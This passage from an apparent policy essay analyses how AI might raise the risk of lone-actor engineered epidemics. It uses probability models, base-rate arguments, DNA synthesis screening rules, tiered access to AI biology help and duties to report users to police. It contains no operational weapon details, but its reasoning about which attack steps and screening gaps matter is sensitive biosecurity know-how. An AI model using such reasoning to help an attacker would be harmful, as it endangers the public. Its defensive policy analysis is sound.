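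Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use a version with seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. In their subjective judgement, ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of these steps easier. This would matter because the chances of success at each step multiply. For example, someone with a 30% chance at each step would succeed about once in 4,600 tries. If a tool doubled the chance at four steps, overall success would be 16 times as likely, or about one in 290.

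The result is different if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance at one step and a 90% chance at each of the other six, for an overall chance of 0.53%. A tool that made the six easy steps certain would raise this only to 1%, while a tool that raised the hard step to 10% would raise it to 5.3%. Intention is also a step. If very few people intend an attack, help with the other steps adds few attacks, but that help still multiplies whatever risk there is.

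The physician John Sotos asked how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. In *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019), he gives each capable person the same small chance of doing so each year. If there are *E* capable people and each has a chance *P*, the chance that nobody acts in a given year is (1 − *P*)^*E*. When *E* × *P* is small, this is close to 1 − *E* × *P*, which leads to a simple rule:

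*expected years before disaster ≈ 1 ÷ (E × P)*

Sotos concluded that our own civilisation would probably survive for decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how few people would use such a power. The formula also works for smaller disasters. With Righetti's central values, it gives these waiting times for an epidemic:

| | Now | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 152,000 | 1.43 million |
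| Epidemics per million capable people per year | 0.0114 | 0.0097 |
| Average wait | 580 years | 73 years |

The average capable person becomes slightly less dangerous, because most of the newcomers are less inclined to attack than the biologists. But there are more than nine times as many capable people, so the wait for an attack still falls to an eighth of what it was.

Sotos's formula assumes that *P* never changes. That may be reasonable for a disaster that ends civilisation, since nobody could learn from it. After an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, governments would tighten controls and other people might copy the attacker, so the wait for a second attack could be much longer or shorter than the wait for the first.

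### What a clean record proves

No lone actor is known to have caused an epidemic. How much this tells us depends on how many people had the chance. If each person makes an attempt with probability *r* a year, and attempts are independent, the chance of none in *N* person-years is (1 − *r*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5% when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *N* person-years without an event:

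*95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ N*

At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%. The table applies the rule to twenty years without an attempt, using the current sizes of Righetti's groups.

| Group | Person-years | Upper bound per million person-years | Righetti's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 3 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 400 million | 0.0075 | 0.03 |
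| Others | 4 billion | 0.00075 | 0.01 |

There are so few biologists that twenty years without an attempt by one couldn't rule out even three times Righetti's rate. For the other two groups, twenty years with truly no attempts would rule out his rates. If those rates held for everyone in each group, science graduates would make 12 attempts in that time and others 40.

At Righetti's rates, the three groups together would make about 80 attempts over thirty years. START's database records 13 pursuits of living agents by individuals over a similar period, and some of those people would not have wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts go unnoticed, or the rates apply only to the few people capable of an attack, or the rates are too high.

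The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any attempt. If the authorities and journalists discover only one attempt in ten, the bound is ten times higher: 0.075 for science graduates, which is compatible with Righetti's rate, and 0.0075 for others, which is still slightly below it. One in ten may be too high, because a month of unsuccessful work in a spare room is easy to hide.

A successful attack would be harder to miss, but there are far fewer years of evidence than person-years. Fifty years without an epidemic caused by a lone actor puts the annual chance below 6%. Ruling out Righetti's present estimate of 0.15% would take about 2,000 such years, and ruling out his estimate of 1.0% with AI would take about 300. The record so far is good evidence that these attacks don't happen every few years, but it is almost no help in judging whether to expect one this century.

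### When the bound stops applying

The bound reflects the conditions in which the record accumulated, and it can fail badly when those conditions change, as vehicle attacks show. The earliest deliberate vehicle attack on the public that Jenkins and Butterworth found was in 1964. If 50 million Americans had been driving for forty years by then, two billion person-years without an attack would have put the rate below 0.0015 per million drivers a year. Since 2013 the rate has been 0.027, eighteen times that bound. Cars were no harder to get in 1964, so the change was in motive, or at least in people's ideas of how to act on it.

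For epidemics, access could also change. Most of the person-years in the record come from people who had little hope of succeeding, so their restraint is a poor guide to what they would do if an attack looked easy.

Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker’s Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, draws a related distinction between threats and risks. A group such as al-Qaeda is a threat, which governments can eventually defeat. The technology for biological attack is a risk, and it will remain available to any later group with a grievance. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, writes that apart from the dum-dum, an expanding bullet, "we cannot point to examples of effective weapons that have not been used". He adds that weapons tend to spread after they have been used successfully, especially when the skills to make them resemble civilian skills.

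If he is right, a clean record partly reflects the lack of an effective weapon, and the first success would raise the rate of later attempts. Hijackings spread in this way. But his rule only covers whether anyone ever uses a weapon. It is a reason not to assume that no one will ever start an epidemic, but we can't use it to estimate whether attempts would come every year or every century. Nuclear weapons spread from one country to nine by his count, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. His examples are also mostly weapons that armies wanted, and an epidemic is much less useful to an army than a better gun.

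### Can anyone model an attacker?

Analysts developed this kind of risk model for engineered systems, such as power stations, whose parts fail by accident. Attackers look for weaknesses and change their plans. Brown and Cox, whose 2011 critique Righetti cites, argued that a defender's probabilities can mislead because attackers act on information the defender doesn't have. The factors in the model are therefore not independent. For example, better laboratory help could increase the number of people who try, and a new obstacle at one step could lead attackers to try another route.

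Righetti accepts the point and accounts for it by doubling the attempt rates of non-specialists, which is a guess. If easier access left their rates unchanged, the annual chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.8%. If it raised them tenfold, because many people had held back only for lack of a feasible method, the chance would be about 6%. Adaptation can also reduce the risk, since attackers may use the same AI to build better bombs instead, and governments can respond to early warnings.

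A simpler complaint is that the inputs are guesses, and that multiplying them makes the result look like a measurement. The report even gives three different figures for the practical success rate of non-specialists: 33% in the summary, 26% in the tables and 50% in the text. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Past data can't settle such disputes, because an attack this decade is unlikely whether the forecast is one in 600 years or one in 6,000.

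Righetti replies that explicit guesses are easier to criticise than vague ones. The error about presidential plots supports him, since readers can find it and work out what it changes. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also has to assume something about attackers, even if it never writes the assumption down. The risk model is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. For example, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% would, on its own, leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million would leave them below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

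In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues doubt the threat models themselves. They point out that access to knowledge is only one part of what an attack requires, and they found little evidence in early studies that chatbots help with the rest. In one study, three small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan an attack. In another, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned teams drawn from 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans of the teams with a language model did not score significantly higher. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues also think biological risk is hard to assess because few robust models of it exist.

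The studies are now out of date, because they tested AI models that are several generations old and measured plans instead of laboratory work. The more general criticism still applies. Better trials can replace guesses about laboratory success with data, but no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the others, and thinks government agencies with secret records of foiled or abandoned plots have the best chance of reducing it.

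## Is it better to restrict access or to find people with the motive?

Nobody knows how many people would try to start an epidemic, but governments and companies still have to decide how to stop them. They can make attacks harder for everyone by restricting access, or they can look for the few people who intend to attack. Restricting access causes a little delay and expense for many legitimate users. Looking for attackers doesn't affect most people, but it can seriously harm someone who is wrongly suspected.

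Restricting access and finding people with the motive can work together. If access controls prevent half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the police stop half of the rest, a quarter remain. Access controls can have a large effect. Hijackings fell sharply once airports searched everyone, though some terrorists switched to other methods.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence, and some make it in their own laboratories with a benchtop machine. Screening is a security check on these orders. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the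 Honor System* that if the sequence raises concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use.

The aim is to keep the physical material from someone who has learned how to make a virus, whether from a textbook, a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model that no company controls.

Righetti counts DNA screening among the defences attackers face outside the laboratory, so his model gives a rough idea of how much it might help. Suppose better screening halved the practical success rate of non-specialists but didn't change the rate for biologists with doctorates, who have good reasons to order unusual DNA. The annual chance of an epidemic today would fall by about 15%, from 0.17% to 0.145%. In his AI scenario it would fall by about 40%, from 1.4% to 0.8%. Screening becomes more valuable as AI helps more novices, because novices are the people it is most likely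 to stop.

The US government published a screening framework in April 2024 as a condition of research funding, and an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main duties:

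| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Refuse work that a verified screening system hasn't authorised |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems |

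An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution.

The policy applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money, and a later administration could change it. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A related bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

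Mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis have unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require both. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June and lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. AI companies have a commercial reason to favour these requirements, since others would bear most of the cost.

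Gammack says that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away business. Suppliers that screen can lose orders to those that don't, so he wants a law that binds everyone. In the Chinese article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Drew Endy of Stanford University says in the same article that NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

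Other governments are considering similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that screening could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to American customers. ChinaTalk recommends including screening in US–China talks on AI, because China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

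### Letting only some people use an AI model's biology skills

AI companies can restrict access to advice in the same way. Zhang explains that a company might limit a model to verified users when it crosses one of the company's danger thresholds, and might not release it publicly if it crosses a higher one. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at computer attacks.

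In biology, tiered access would let anyone ask how vaccines work, but only scientists with a confirmed identity and employer could get detailed help with dangerous pathogens. This should keep most novices from the most useful advice while letting legitimate research continue. It would do little to stop a malicious specialist, who would qualify for the higher tier.

Governments have mostly left these decisions to the companies. Zhang says that laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but rules on biological and computer misuse have rarely required specific safeguards. He adds that the companies' policies are largely untested and may not hold under pressure.

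Tiered access is hardest on people who have good reasons to ask but can't easily prove it, such as students, small companies and scientists at little-known institutions. It could still be better for researchers than refusing everyone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude during an outbreak, and verified access could have solved that problem.

### How often do lone actors reveal their plans?

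Looking for people with a motive works only if they give some sign of it. Studies of lone terrorists differ on how often this happens. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26% disclosed specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21% shared details of their plans. Hamm and Spaaij (2015) found that 76% leaked something.

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. For example, a man who tells a friend that people will soon know his name has leaked something, but he has not disclosed a specific intention or any details. The samples also differ, since Hamm and Spaaij studied American cases and Ellis and colleagues studied European ones. After an attack, investigators question people who knew the attacker, and remarks that nobody noticed at the time start to look like warnings. But if the person who heard a remark keeps quiet, nobody else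 may ever learn of it.

A leak helps police stop an attack only if someone reports it and the police can act on it. Suppose people report half of the specific plans they hear about, and police prevent half of the reported attacks. If 26% of attackers disclose a specific plan, police would stop 6.5% of attacks. If 76% leak something and the same rates apply, police would stop 19%, but vague remarks are less likely to prompt a report and harder to act on.

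These studies mostly concern people who planned shootings or bombings. Someone working on an epidemic attack would need months, which allows more time for a careless remark or for a flatmate to notice something odd. But the studies measure how many known terrorists had talked beforehand, whereas a police officer or an AI company has to work out which of the people who talk, if any, will attack.

### When almost everyone is innocent

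Suppose that a company has a million users, one of whom is dangerous, and a test that gives the right answer 99% of the time for dangerous and innocent people alike. The test will probably flag the dangerous user. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,999, or about 10,000 innocent people. The general formula is:

*chance that a flagged user is dangerous = dangerous users flagged ÷ all users flagged*

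Here that is 0.99 ÷ 10,001, or about one in 10,000. The test is accurate, but there are so many innocent users that its false alarms far outnumber the one attacker it correctly identifies.

A company can apply further checks to the people it has flagged. In the table, each check is also assumed to be 99% accurate, with mistakes unrelated to those of the earlier checks.

| Checks passed through | Innocent users still flagged | Chance that the dangerous user is still flagged | Flagged users who are dangerous |
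|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 98% | 1 in 100 |
| Three | 1 | 97% | 1 in 2 |

Real checks would do much worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A human reviewer could mistake a novelist's questions about a plague for a threat for the same reason the software did. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, it would leave 5,000 innocent people under suspicion instead of 100.

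Searching for dangerous people works better where they are less rare. Suppose a DNA supplier applies the same 99% test to 1,000 customers whose orders matched a dangerous sequence, and one of them is dangerous. It would flag about ten innocent customers, so about one in eleven flagged customers would be dangerous. Wrongly flagging someone would also do less harm, since the supplier can start by asking what the order is for. Screening people who seek access can therefore find those with a motive better than searching everyone's conversations.

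### Should AI companies report users to the police?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting has made this question urgent. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's safety team flagged the shooter's conversations in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Whistleblowers claimed that senior leaders overruled recommendations to contact the police. If they are right, human reviewers had recognised the danger, and a legal duty to report it might have led to a warning.

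*Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (Lior, 2026) compares such a requirement with the duty that most US states place on therapists. The therapists' duty goes back to the case of Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior thinks a duty for AI companies may be easier to justify in one respect, because they don't have a therapist's strict obligation of confidentiality.

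But she points out that a therapist sees dozens of patients, whereas an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical training. A duty to report everyone that software flags would be unworkable, because with 900 million users, a 1% false alarm rate would produce nine million reports about innocent people. Real conversations also contain a lot of distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The Spokesman-Review's *WA considers requiring AI companies to add mental health safeguards* puts that at about 1.2 million people. Many of them need help, but very few are planning to kill anyone else.

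The case for reporting is stronger after human review. The Journal found hundreds of users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, far fewer than nine million, and police forces around the world could look into a few hundred reports. Most would probably still concern harmless people, and a report can have serious consequences. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

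The existing rules fit epidemics badly. The therapist's duty protects an identifiable person, but the victims of an epidemic could be anyone. OpenAI reports threats that are credible and imminent, and someone two months into a year-long project may not be an imminent danger. A better rule for biology would drop the imminence requirement and cover users who have stated a wish to kill many people and taken a practical step towards it. This would exclude most novelists and students, along with people who are only angry.

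A duty to report could also backfire. If the law punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they would send the police every doubtful case. Users with violent thoughts might stop confiding in chatbots or switch to models that nobody monitors, and investigators would then lose evidence they now have. DNA suppliers are in a simpler position under NSTM-6, because flagged orders are much rarer than disturbing conversations.

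### Vetting people who already have access

DNA screening and AI safeguards designed to stop novices would do little to stop a trusted scientist who intended harm. In Righetti's model, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the present risk, so checks on people who work in laboratories could matter more than the small number of these biologists suggests.

The United States requires government approval for anyone who works with select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as especially dangerous. The FBI checks applicants for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or involvement with terrorism, and refuses very few of them. Researchers must renew their approval at least every three years, and employers must assess the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents and keep watching for problems.

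The number of refusals is a poor measure of how many attacks the programme prevents. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the FBI refuses 50. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 attempts per million person-years, all 10,000 would make about 0.09 attempts in thirty years. Even if the FBI refused every future attacker, more than 99% of the people it turned away would never have attacked anyone. Some dangerous people may also not apply because they expect to be refused, so they would not be counted among the applicants or the refusals.

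These checks began in 2003, after the anthrax letters. Bruce Ivins kept his access to anthrax until 2007, so if he sent the letters, the checks failed to identify him for several years. A criminal record check can't reveal what someone intends. Colleagues and supervisors are better placed to notice a change in behaviour, but stricter questions about mental health could lead scientists to hide their problems, as some pilots do. Heavy vetting may also discourage good scientists from studying the diseases that most need vaccines.

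### Do warnings create interest?

Leitenberg thinks public warnings helped draw al-Qaeda to biological weapons, and warnings about AI could do the same. If some people hold back only because they think biological weapons are too hard to make, announcing that AI has made this feasible could persuade them to start. The June open letter may have had some of this effect, since it publicized AI's potential to erode the barriers to biological weapons.

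But suppliers, lawmakers and hospitals can't prepare for a danger that nobody will describe to them. Congress would have little reason to pass a screening law if experts discussed the need for it only in secret. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a defence works, and can help a company or agency hide poor performance. By 2026 AI companies, newspapers and governments had discussed the subject so widely that silence from any one of them would have kept few people from hearing about it.

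A general warning and a detailed account of a weakness have different effects, though. Lawmakers need to know that screening is incomplete, but not which supplier is likely to miss a particular order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) build this distinction into their goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious customer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

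Under such a system, officials could publish overall results and give the details only to the suppliers who have to fix the problems. The public would have to trust officials more than if everything were published, but an attacker would have to assume that any order could lead to discovery.

Some defences need hardly any secrecy. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help against natural and deliberate epidemics, and a government that publicised them might deter an attacker by making an attack look less likely to succeed.
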